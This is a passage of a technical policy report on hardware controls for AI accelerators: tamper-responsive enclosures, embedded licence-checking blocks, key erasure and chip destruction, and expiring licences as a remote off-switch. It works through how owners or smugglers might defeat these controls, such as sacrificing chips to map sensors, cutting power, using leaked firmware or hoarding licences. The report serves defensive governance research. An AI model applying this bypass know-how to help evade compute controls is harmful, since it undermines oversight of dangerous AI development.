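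NVIDIA's H100 has signed firmware and keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory. It also supports confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine and signs a statement of what is running. Manufacturers developed these features mainly for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari notes that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope. Researchers with physical access have defeated confidential-computing hardware, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) discusses recent examples. These attacks matter far more when the suspect is the machine's owner, who has physical access, than when cloud customers need protection from one another.

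An owner who can reach the chip may get past the firmware, so the firmware depends on the enclosure. The enclosure may also depend on the firmware. If firmware decides whether a sensor reading counts as a breach, one bug could defeat both layers. Designers can avoid this by giving the sensors their own simple circuits, but the whole fleet would still depend on the same signing key.

### Thousands of checks inside the chip

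Petrie's embedded off-switch, the most detailed proposal for redundancy inside an accelerator, is intended to work even after an attacker has opened the enclosure and replaced the firmware. It has thousands of licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, each of which controls one simple operation. For example, a block might read the first bit of an address and send the data left for a 0 and right for a 1. A single block without a valid licence can corrupt the chip's results. The transistors that check the licence sit right beside those that do the essential work, so trying to remove the check may ruin the chip.

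This makes physical editing extremely unreliable. Suppose an attacker can bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of bypassing 10,000 blocks without damage is then 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. With only 1,000 blocks, it would be 37%. This chance is the survival rate *s* in the previous section's cost formula, and a very low *s* makes each unlocked chip very expensive.

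Petrie claims that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a share of the transistors, which equals the share of the area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip.

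Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight limit, because defences against glitches and side channels take up a lot of space in smart cards and payment terminals. If each block needed five times as many transistors, packed half as densely, 10,000 blocks would occupy about 5% of the chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and at 5% where regulations require it. The design therefore looks affordable even on pessimistic assumptions, though perhaps with fewer blocks. The estimates leave out the engineering work of fitting thousands of blocks into a chip designed to be as fast as possible.

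Having many blocks does not protect against a flaw they all share, such as a logical error in the design or a way to forge the signatures. A disturbance to a shared power supply could also affect many blocks at once, so Petrie proposes that the blocks run their critical checks at random times.

Against shared flaws, Petrie would mix four types of block on the same chip.

| Type of block | What it avoids | What it still depends on |
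|---|---|---|
| Main design | Storing a secret on the chip | Random numbers and public-key signatures |
| Licence counter | Random numbers | Public-key signatures, and a high-voltage circuit that several blocks may share |
| Symmetric key | Public-key signatures | Random numbers and a secret key stored on the chip |
| Stored bits | All cryptography | Random numbers and thousands of secret bits stored on the chip |

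These types work as layers because any one of them can stop the chip from computing correctly even if the others fail. An attacker who used a quantum computer to forge the signatures for the first two types would still face the other two.

Each alternative has its own weaknesses. A licence counter records each licence by permanently altering a tiny piece of memory. This needs a high voltage, and an attacker might be able to disable the shared circuit that supplies it. A stored-bits block holds 10,000 secret bits and requires a different selection of 50 each time. Petrie calculates that 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the bits, leaving an attacker to guess an average of about 25 of the next 50. That would take 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. But an attacker who could keep restarting the block until it selected mostly revealed bits might succeed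 in weeks or less, so the design would also have to limit restarts.

Mixing designs doesn't protect against a compromise of the authority that issues licences for all the types, and may even make that authority a more attractive target. In the main design, the chip holds only a public key. The last two types require the authority to keep a copy of each chip's secrets, and a thief who stole those records could license the corresponding blocks.

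The designs are also all vulnerable to tampering before the chips leave the factory. Ansari argues that a state's most serious option is to insert a back door during design, manufacture or packaging, because it would spread through an entire production run, whereas editing thousands of finished chips is implausibly expensive. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that hidden alterations are becoming harder to find as chips grow more complex, although the same complexity also makes security features harder for attackers to find.

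O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design between chips, for example by building important parts from reconfigurable logic, so that a successful attack would work on only a fraction of the fleet. Replacing accelerators every two or three years would also help if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last.

Scattered blocks and enclosures complement each other. Ansari notes that the blocks have no single point of failure but are exposed across the chip, while an enclosure is easier to harden but makes all protection depend on one barrier. When the two are combined, an attacker who opens the enclosure must still bypass thousands of blocks. On paper, this is the most convincing combination proposed so far, as long as the factory and the licensing authority can be trusted.

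### What engineers have built and tested

Petrie's off-switch remains a paper design, with no reported prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a finding that enforcement mechanisms in general are still largely policy proposals that lack the circuit-level detail needed to build them. The paper itself proposes hardware that slows AI work by degrees instead of only allowing or blocking it.

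*LLA* (2025) attaches locking units to an accelerator's arithmetic circuits so that a model gives poor results without the right key. The idea is similar to Petrie's, but it is meant to protect the model's owner from piracy. *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments with an architecture for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built from field-programmable gate arrays (chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture). Neither paper tests thousands of independent blocks in a data-centre GPU.

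Enclosures are not much further along. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described work on a proof of concept for flexHEG that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit. This prototype was not intended to meet all of the report's security requirements. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a tamper-resistant GPU module would take 18 months to four years to build.

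The most relevant current test is one planned by Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, protected by overlapping checks on their identity, power use, network traffic and software. A government-funded research institute will direct attacks on them, including physical tampering, without showing Lucid its test plan in advance. There are no results yet, but they will be public even if the defences fail. The test does not cover tamper-responsive enclosures or embedded blocks, and Lucid acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem.

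Some researchers would leave the accelerators unmodified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster, so that an inspector can later check the owner's account of what the cluster did. The device's components already exist, and a small demonstration would need only a server and a rack. But at full scale the main technical challenges would be physical security and adversarial testing, so this approach would rely even more heavily on the guards, cameras and inspectors of the outermost layer.

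## Erasing data, disabling a chip and destroying it

When a device detects a breach, it can erase its secrets, permanently stop the chip from computing, or physically destroy the chip. The right choice depends on what the attacker wants. Erasure protects a signing key or a model's weights from a thief, but it may leave the chip working. Disabling the chip suits a control meant to limit future use, but it does nothing about data the attacker has already copied. Destruction also prevents future use, and it leaves less for an attacker to repair or examine.

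An alarm from the enclosure's sensors would normally trigger any of these responses, and each can take effect within milliseconds. They differ more in how much the owner can recover. The owner may have a backup of erased data, and some devices accept new keys, but the owner of a disabled or destroyed chip has to buy another.

### Erasing keys and data

Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of secret keys and other sensitive data. It is fast when the device's memory is encrypted, because deleting a 256-bit key makes all the data there unreadable at once. Overwriting the data would take longer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move about 3 terabytes a second, so filling the memory with zeros would take at least 27 milliseconds, and the chip would have to keep working throughout.

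Deleting a key does not protect data that the chip holds unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, although dedicated circuits might reduce this. The device must also erase the keys it shares with other accelerators. Developers spread large models across many chips that constantly exchange data, and an attacker who obtained one chip's shared keys could read what its neighbours send.

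Unencrypted data can also remain in memory for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer if the attacker chills the chips. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory that destroys its own contents whenever it is switched on, so that a thief who moves it to another machine finds nothing. This requires only small changes to the memory chip and no battery. The defence depends on the memory reliably detecting that it has been switched on. An attacker might try to prevent this by supplying a very low voltage, but the proposed circuit reacts to any rise from zero.

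A device that derives its encryption key from its enclosure does not need to erase the key while powered off, because damage to the mesh makes the encrypted data unreadable.

An alarm need not cause permanent loss. Thales, a French company, sells security modules that store keys for banks and other firms. Its *Tamper Events* describes how overheating, removing a card or opening the case locks the module until a security officer clears the alarm. *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*, also from Thales, distinguishes events that require only a restart from those after which the owner can recover the module's contents only from a backup. Three failed log-ins by the security officer fall into the second group.

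A developer who keeps backups can tolerate erasing model weights to stop a thief, because only the work done since the last backup is lost. But if a treaty bans a model, erasing it from one chip or destroying the chip achieves little while copies exist elsewhere, so the control has to cover the copies too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could encrypt weights before releasing them, so that only specified other devices can decrypt them. At least two devices would need to be able to decrypt each backup, or a single false trigger could make the backup useless.

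### When erasing a key disables the device

Some products erase a key that they cannot run without. IBM's 4769 coprocessor is a plug-in card that stores keys and performs cryptography. IBM warns buyers that any tamper alarm, even an accidental one, destroys the card's device key and leaves the card permanently inoperable. IBM's *Disabling the cryptographic coprocessor on a type 4764 card* describes how owners of an older card can retire it in the same way.

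An accelerator could work similarly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to start up. The silicon would remain intact, so anyone who could supply the missing information could make the chip work again. This is a minor weakness in a security card, whose processor is worth little to a thief. It is more serious in an accelerator, which costs tens of thousands of dollars and can run any owner's computations.

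The weakness is most serious if every chip needs the same information, such as shared firmware that a rogue employee might leak. If a copy costs $5 million in bribes and the attacker has 100,000 chips, that is only $50 per chip. The signature check at start-up might not help, because the leaked firmware is the manufacturer's own.

A safer design would delete something unique to each chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention calibration constants, the settings that a chip's input and output circuits need to work reliably. One chip's constants may not suit another, so a single leak would not restore every chip. But Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with a working tuning procedure could find the right settings again. Erasure therefore reliably disables an accelerator only if the missing information is unique to the chip and very hard to recreate.

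If a chip can run without its secrets, an attacker who wants only the hardware doesn't have to avoid setting off the tamper alarm. A smuggler building a private cluster can break open the enclosure, let the keys be erased and start using the chips. The chips can no longer sign location reports, but the smuggler doesn't plan to send any. Erasure alone therefore adds little to the cost of the attack, because avoiding the alarm would have been the expensive part.

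### Disabling or destroying the hardware

Antifuses could disable the hardware itself. These are tiny memory cells that start as open circuits and become permanent connections when the chip applies a high voltage. Petrie and Aarne propose embedding thousands or millions of them throughout an accelerator and designing the chip to work only when they form a particular pattern. If the chip detected tampering, it would connect many more, breaking the pattern in a way no later command could undo. Manufacturers already use antifuses to store keys and settings, but using them to disable an accelerator would require a new chip design. In April 2026, Ansari classified both flexHEG's fuse-blowing response and Petrie's embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

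A voltage surge could disable chips that were not designed to be disabled. Capacitors beside the accelerator would charge during normal operation and discharge into it when the sensors detected a breach. Petrie and Aarne think this suits retrofitting because it needs fairly simple circuits around the chip and no changes to the chip itself. 3DTested's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes a related prototype that works at a much smaller scale. The chip, which the University of Vermont developed with the semiconductor company Marvell, uses raised voltages to destroy the circuit behind its encryption key. The voltages either displace metal atoms until a wire breaks or make transistors short-circuit. Ruining a whole accelerator is harder because accelerators can work with some sections disabled. Manufacturers routinely sell them with a few faulty sections switched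 off, so a surge that damages only part of one may still leave the attacker with a usable chip.

Heat can destroy the chip. The usual proposal is to coat the chip's surface with a thin layer of reactive material that a small electrical pulse would ignite. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* reports an add-on module that breaks up a memory chip in less than a millisecond and does not need a specially designed chip. The method may not work as well on an accelerator, which is larger and sits against a plate that carries heat away.

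*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported tests of small explosive charges on an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The speaker argued that physical destruction is a stronger guarantee than zeroization and that the method is ready for immediate use, but only four of the eight trials clearly destroyed the chip. Data centres would also need permits, trained staff and approval to transport the devices.

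| Response | What is lost | Can it be added to existing accelerators? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key erasure | Keys and the data they encrypt | Yes, for keys held in an added module | On sale in security modules |
| Enclosure-derived key | Access to encrypted data | Yes, if an enclosure fits | Research prototypes |
| Antifuse bits | The chip's function | No, needs a new chip design | On paper for this purpose |
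| Voltage surge | The chip's function | Probably | Prototype that destroys a key circuit |
| Heat-producing layer | The chip itself | Possibly | Prototype that destroys a memory chip |
| Explosive charge | The chip itself | Possibly | Mixed results on a GPU |

Unlike disabling a chip, destroying it can also protect its design. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) points out that wiping data and burning fuses can protect keys but does not stop an attacker from studying the circuits and copying them. However, an attacker who wants the design of a commercial accelerator can buy another one to study. Widespread damage from antifuses should limit a chip's future use as well as an explosion would, and it would be far safer. The main argument for heat or explosives is that they might work on chips that already exist.

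### The race between detection and response

A response is useful only if it finishes before the attacker reaches what it protects. The condition is

detection time + response time < time the attacker needs after first disturbing a sensor.

The device has time to respond to a drill. If the mesh is 5 millimetres from the nearest important wire and the drill advances 1 millimetre per second, the attacker needs five seconds to reach the wire, while active sensors can react within milliseconds. A laser pulse or a voltage glitch can take effect in microseconds, so the device would have to detect the preparations, such as the opening of the enclosure, or withstand the attack itself. For his off-switch, Petrie suggests glitch detectors that reset a circuit's usage allowance when they sense such an attack. The circuit would then stop working until it received a new licence, so a false alarm would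 cause no permanent damage.

Attackers can also try to disable the response before they trigger it, most simply by cutting the power. If the device has no battery, its sensors then stop working and the attacker can open the enclosure without triggering the response. A battery outside the enclosure is easier to replace than one inside, but the attacker can reach it, so the device must treat its disconnection as tampering.

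Erasure has the advantage that it can work without power, because a device can store its keys in memory that loses them when the power is cut. IBM tells owners of its 4767 coprocessor never to remove battery power, because doing so wipes the protected memory and permanently disables the card. Blowing fuses or igniting a reactive layer takes energy at the moment of attack, so the device needs a battery or a charged capacitor inside the enclosure. Either may run down if the chip sits in a warehouse for long enough.

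The designer must then decide what happens when the battery runs low. If the device disables itself while it still has enough energy, it will ruin chips whose owners only neglected maintenance. If it waits, an attacker can store stolen chips until the battery is too weak to trigger the response. A key derived from the enclosure avoids this problem for data, but avoids it for the hardware only if the chip needs that data to run.

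### What disablement does to the price of an attack

Disablement can make an attack far more expensive because it costs the attacker chips. In the base case of the earlier cost formula, with $500 of research and $500 of work on each $30,000 chip and a survival rate of 90%, each usable chip costs about $34,400. Now suppose that the threat of disablement forces the attacker to spend $10,000 of careful work on each chip, and that only 30% survive. Each usable chip then costs

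($500 + $10,000 + $30,000) / 0.3 = $135,000.

Most of the increase comes from the ruined chips. The extra work alone would raise the cost to $45,000, while the lower survival rate alone would raise it to about $103,000. With $1 billion to spend, the secret project Petrie considers could unlock about 7,100 chips, down from 28,000 in the base case and below the 10,000 the defender is trying to deny it. As before, the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published a survival rate for attacks on a protected accelerator.

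The result is less reassuring if the attacker is a state that already owns the chips and decides to leave a treaty. Suppose it has a million chips. Its new costs are $50 million for research and $10,000 of work per chip, or about $10 billion. It loses 700,000 chips and keeps 300,000, at a cost of $33,500 per working chip. A government that expected AI to decide a war might accept this, and 300,000 chips are enough for a very large training run. Disablement would still shrink its fleet by 70%, and working on a million chips would take time, during which the other parties could respond.

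### Sacrificing some chips to learn how to save the rest

The survival rate of 30% also assumes that attackers never improve. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* says a principal problem of tamper protection is that an attacker often has more than one chip, and cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper resistance. The attacker can ruin some chips to learn where the sensors are and how the response works, then use that knowledge to keep the others intact.

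These sacrifices are cheap compared with the prize. Suppose the attacker ruins 1,000 chips and finds a method that leaves 90% of the remaining chips intact. The ruined chips cost $30 million, or $300 for each of the 100,000 chips that the attacker then unlocks. Even if the method still takes $10,000 of work per chip, the cost of each usable chip falls from $135,000 to

($500 + $300 + $10,000 + $30,000) / 0.9 ≈ $45,300.

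With practice, the attacker has removed almost nine-tenths of the extra cost that disablement imposed. A destructive response therefore deters a large attack only if chips keep failing after the attacker understands how it works.

One remedy is to give every chip different secrets, so that reading the key from one does not unlock another. Petrie recommends this for any off-switch circuit that stores a secret. Unique secrets work well against an attacker who has to extract them, but they do not help against one who has learned to stop the sensors from triggering, because the chip then keeps its secrets and runs normally.

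Manufacturers could also produce several physical layouts from the same logical design, as Petrie suggests, so that a map of one layout would not show an attacker where to cut another. Suppose there are ten layouts, and each takes another $50 million of research and 1,000 ruined chips to defeat. The research and ruined chips then come to $800 million, or $8,000 for each of the 100,000 chips, and the cost of each usable chip rises from $45,300 to about $53,300. This is a modest gain, and the manufacturer would have to pay for ten sets of the masks used to print the chips. Variation helps more against an attacker with fewer chips, who has to spread the cost of research over fewer of them.

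The most persuasive reply is that some attacks are hard to carry out no matter how well the attacker understands them. Petrie notes that the circuits in advanced accelerators have features smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. An attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, any of which could ruin the chip. Petrie also proposes duplicating parts of each block so that a single edit is not enough to bypass it.

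Practice could still greatly improve the attacker's chances. The earlier figure of one surviving chip in 22,000 assumed that an attacker bypasses each of 10,000 blocks safely 99.9% of the time. At 99.99%, the survival rate rises to 37%, and at 99.999% it reaches 90%. The defence therefore depends on the limits of the editing tools, which will improve, and on the attacker not finding a shortcut that defeats all the blocks together. Even so, this is much better than relying on the attacker not learning how the alarm works.

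Practice is especially valuable to a thief who wants model weights, because the thief may have only one chance at the machine that holds them but can rehearse on identical hardware bought openly. A company or state cheating in secret has to explain the chips it ruins, though it may be able to hide some among ordinary failures. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times, and that Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

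## Remote shutdown and licences that expire

The tamper responses in the previous section act only when a sensor detects tampering, so they cannot stop a chip that nobody has opened. A smuggled accelerator, or one whose owner has broken a treaty, can run for years inside an intact enclosure. An authority can stop such a chip remotely by sending it a shutdown command, or by making it depend on a licence and declining to renew that licence.

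### Why a command may never arrive

A command works well if the owner will pass it on, or can be punished for refusing. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million per day. If the owner agrees to stop, the chip may need no special control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests unplugging the data centre, which other parties could confirm from its power draw or thermal images. Unplugging it would also stop any unrelated computers in the building, so the AI chips should have their own building.

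An unwilling owner can block the shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, filtering its traffic or putting it in a shielded room. Petrie sees no reliable way to send an "off" signal to such a chip, especially if nobody knows where it is. Signing the command proves who sent it but doesn't help it reach the chip. The authority may not learn that the command has failed, because it receives no signal from either a disconnected chip or one that has shut down.

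With an expiring licence, the chip shuts down unless it receives a renewal message, so an owner who blocks the message causes the shutdown. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding to stop the brakes from coming on. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

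Expiry is slower than a shutdown command, since the chip keeps running until its licence lapses. An authority could use both, so that chips with cooperative owners stop at once and the rest stop when their licences lapse. Expiry removes the need to deliver a command to the chip, but the chip still needs protection against an owner who tries to bypass the licence check.

A location check can have the same effect as an expiring licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves when moved to an unauthorised area. If a chip regularly needs a response from a trusted server to confirm its location, whoever runs the server can stop the chip by not responding. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous, so that the operator cannot single out one chip, and having several states run the servers.

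### The licence exchange

Petrie's embedded off-switch is a detailed example of how a licence could work. Small circuits called security blocks are scattered through the accelerator, and each one goes through the following exchange with an authoriser, such as a national regulator.

1. The block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The licence will be valid only for that number, so the owner cannot save an old licence and use it again.
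2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key. The owner cannot write a licence without this key, and cannot get the key by opening the chip, which holds only the matching public key.
3. The block checks the signature and the number, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance. The check catches forged licences, altered ones and those issued for another block.
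4. Each operation that the block controls takes one unit from the allowance. Without this step, a single licence would allow unlimited use.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls and the chip stops computing correctly. No message has to arrive. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner cannot restore an old balance by restarting.

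The nonces are 128 bits long, which makes an accidental repeat extremely unlikely. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would still be about 10⁻²⁵.

The exchange does not require a secure connection, because anyone who tampers with the messages can only prevent the chip from getting a licence. It also works without a network, because the owner of an isolated data centre could carry the nonces out on a storage device and bring the licences back. Petrie estimates that about 10 kilobytes would have to leave the chip, although 10,000 separate nonces would come to 160 kilobytes. Some owners may object to either amount, because they cannot tell a random number from an encrypted secret.

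The cryptography also cannot show who is using the chip. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and later resells them to a Chinese firm. NVIDIA or the US government could refuse further licences, but only if one of them found out about the sale. Until then, the Indian company could keep requesting licences and passing them on.

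### From export controls to a pause button

In January 2024, two American think tanks published proposals to enforce export controls through licensing. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) called for a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, it had a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could decline to renew the licence if the owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a required inspection of its workload. The firmware check would also force owners to install security fixes.

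CNAS proposed introducing the licences in stages, beginning with firmware updates for chips exported to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and then hardware secure enough to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

Under the other proposal, RAND's offline licensing, each licence would allow a chip to do a limited amount of processing. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence ran out would drop to 1% of its normal performance, and RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already built into a processor. The comparison shows that customers will accept licensed hardware, but not that the licence would withstand a government trying to break it.

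*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The chip accepts a licence only if the identity matches and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz would use up in 6.8 days.

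Petrie thought a proof of concept might take three months and deployment less than a year, since public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100 already had the necessary security features. But an attacker who gets past the firmware defeats the whole control. The embedded off-switch, which Petrie published the following year, replaces this one check with thousands, but it requires a new chip.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends the idea from smuggling to treaties. A national regulator or treaty body would set each operator's quota of computation and could halt AI development by refusing to renew the quotas, a mechanism the paper calls a pause button. Progress has been slow. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS licence as a proposal and noted that existing versions of the technology would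 need hardening.

### The precedent of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have had a similar control since the early 1960s. A permissive action link is a coded lock that, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, does not allow "arming or firing of a weapon until an authorized code has been entered." Without the code, the weapon stays locked, just as a chip with an expired licence stays off.

President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks' history, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats they guard against, but says they were originally meant to guard against US allies. Like exported accelerators, these weapons were on the territory of governments their supplier did not entirely trust.

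The comparison fails in two ways. A stored bomb deters attack even while locked, but an accelerator is useful only while unlocked. The bomb also needs a code only in the rare event that a president decides to use it, whereas the accelerator needs new permission every few days for years, so any fault in the licensing system interrupts ordinary work.

A chip's owner is also in a stronger position to defeat a lock than someone who stole a nuclear weapon would have been. Soldiers guarded the weapons, and a thief would have had little time before somebody came looking, whereas a chip's owner has no such deadline. The closest nuclear parallel is Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its territory after 1991 but could not operate them because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up, so the case does not show how long the locks would have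 held.

Bellovin notes in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* that the latest versions of the nuclear locks disable the warhead after too many wrong codes. This makes sense for a code of 6 or 12 digits, which an attacker might guess, but it would be harmful on a chip. Nobody can realistically guess a digital signature, so the feature would add almost no security, and a saboteur could use it to disable chips by sending them bad licences.

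American commanders resisted the locks partly because they feared that a malfunction would disable their weapons in a crisis. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair later said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for this reason. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a missile, and Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that Blair confused permissive action links with other controls. Like the commanders, the owners of licensed chips would fear being locked out at the worst moment, and longer licences would reduce that fear.

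### How long a licence should last

A longer licence keeps chips running through longer outages, but also lets them run for longer after the authority withdraws permission. Let *L* be the length of the licence and *r* the time between renewals. If an outage begins just before a renewal is due, the chip can run for another *L* − *r*. If the authority withdraws permission just after a renewal, the chip can run for the full *L*. Seven-day licences renewed daily therefore keep chips running through a six-day outage, but allow up to seven days of unauthorised use.

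A large cluster can do a lot in a week. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100), and uses 40% of their capacity. In seven days, or 604,800 seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a quarter of 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The table gives the figures for other licence lengths, all with daily renewal.

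| Licence length | Outage it survives | Operations after withdrawal, 10,000 chips | Operations after withdrawal, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 6.9 × 10²³ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 6 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 29 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 89 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A seven-day licence looks reasonable for 10,000 chips, but 100,000 chips would exceed the EU threshold in about three days. Owners of large clusters should therefore get shorter licences, and they can also better afford backup links to the authoriser. Even a 10,000-chip cluster, however, could use its last seven-day licence to finish a training run that was already nearly complete.

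Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could stop working unless they install a firmware update about every three months, and that the authority could shorten this interval in an emergency. But a chip already authorised to run for 90 days could keep working until that period ended.

The table assumes that each renewal restores the allowance to its full length. In Petrie's off-switch, however, each licence adds to whatever is left. If every daily licence added seven days, a chip would gain six spare days each day, and after a month it could run for another six months without a new licence. The authoriser should grant seven days at first and one day at each renewal, or the blocks should cap the allowance.

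Counting operations instead of time creates another loophole. An allowance that covers seven days at full speed lasts 17.5 days at 40% utilisation, and the 10,000 chips could perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations before the allowance ran out. Petrie's firmware version counts clock cycles, which track running time more closely.

Power cuts are harder to deal with, because in both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. A chip with six days left can work through a network failure, but if the power also fails for a moment, it cannot restart without a new licence. In the firmware version, the owner could keep spare licences for such an emergency, but could also hoard them in case the authority withdrew permission. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. The off-switch prevents hoarding but also rules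 out emergency spares, because nobody can sign a licence for a nonce that the block has not yet generated. Petrie therefore recommends emergency channels such as satellite links.

### Slower chips, smaller clusters and suspension

A chip without a valid licence can be slowed instead of stopped. At RAND's 1% setting, the owner could still save work, run tests and load a new licence. The 10,000 chips in the example would need about 29 days at normal speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, but almost eight years at 1%. The limit is much weaker for a larger fleet, because a million slowed chips can do as much as 10,000 at full speed and could also reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. For a company that uses its chips to serve customers, 1% would be little better than a shutdown.

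*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that RAND's second proposal, fixed set, would restrict networking so that owners could not combine GPUs into large clusters. A chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of pre-authorised chips. Ansari describes a version that limits traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. The owner could still run many existing models. Castro, who opposes licensing, considers this restriction much less controversial.

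Limiting the speed of connections between chips may not work for long, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links, though these models are small compared with the leading ones. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without also blocking legitimate scientific computing.

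Petrie and colleagues propose that an unlicensed chip could fall back to a baseline ruleset, a list of uses that no authority can take away. The baseline might allow any work on a small cluster, or specific approved tasks such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. Many companies that only run models might then never need a licence. But the authority could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because an owner who benefited from a loophole could decline the update.

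States could also commit to limiting their own chips for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early. Expiry would then end the restriction rather than the permission. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each party renew its commitment well before the end date, so that a failure to renew would warn the others.

These settings are easier to reverse than a blown fuse but harder to build securely than a simple off-switch. A security block in Petrie's design protects the chip by spoiling its results, but a slowed chip must still compute correctly, so designers might have to put a slow mode in the firmware or a separate controller. An attacker would then have fewer parts to defeat.

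Suspension is the simplest reversible response. The chip stops when its licence lapses and restarts, undamaged, when it receives a new one. An authority could suspend a suspicious cluster while it investigated, and restore it if the owner turned out to be innocent.

### When a lapse becomes permanent

Suspension can still cause losses. If a licence expires during a training run, the owner may lose all work since the last backup. Petrie's security blocks could make this worse, because they may corrupt results before anyone notices that the allowance has run out. The chip should warn its owner well before either runs out.

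A long suspension also uses up the chip's working life. If a $30,000 accelerator loses its value evenly over four years, each month of suspension costs $625 per chip, or $6.25 million for 10,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that older accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. For a frontier developer, a suspension that long is as final as destroying the chip, even if the chip works afterwards.

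The lapse is permanent if no valid licence can ever arrive, for example because the authoriser has lost its signing keys. A chip could also run out of space to record the licences it has used. Petrie suggests that the firmware version keep this record in one-time fuses, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, daily licences would use up the supply in just over three months and weekly licences in less than two years, after which the chip would reject every new licence. The off-switch's licence-counter blocks avoid this with about 2,000 bits, enough for five years of daily licences.

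Suspension leaves the hardware intact, so the owner still has a reason to attack it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the device enforce its rules through non-destructive control of the accelerator, and that permanent disablement be reserved for tampering with the enclosure.

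## Whether inspection can replace destruction

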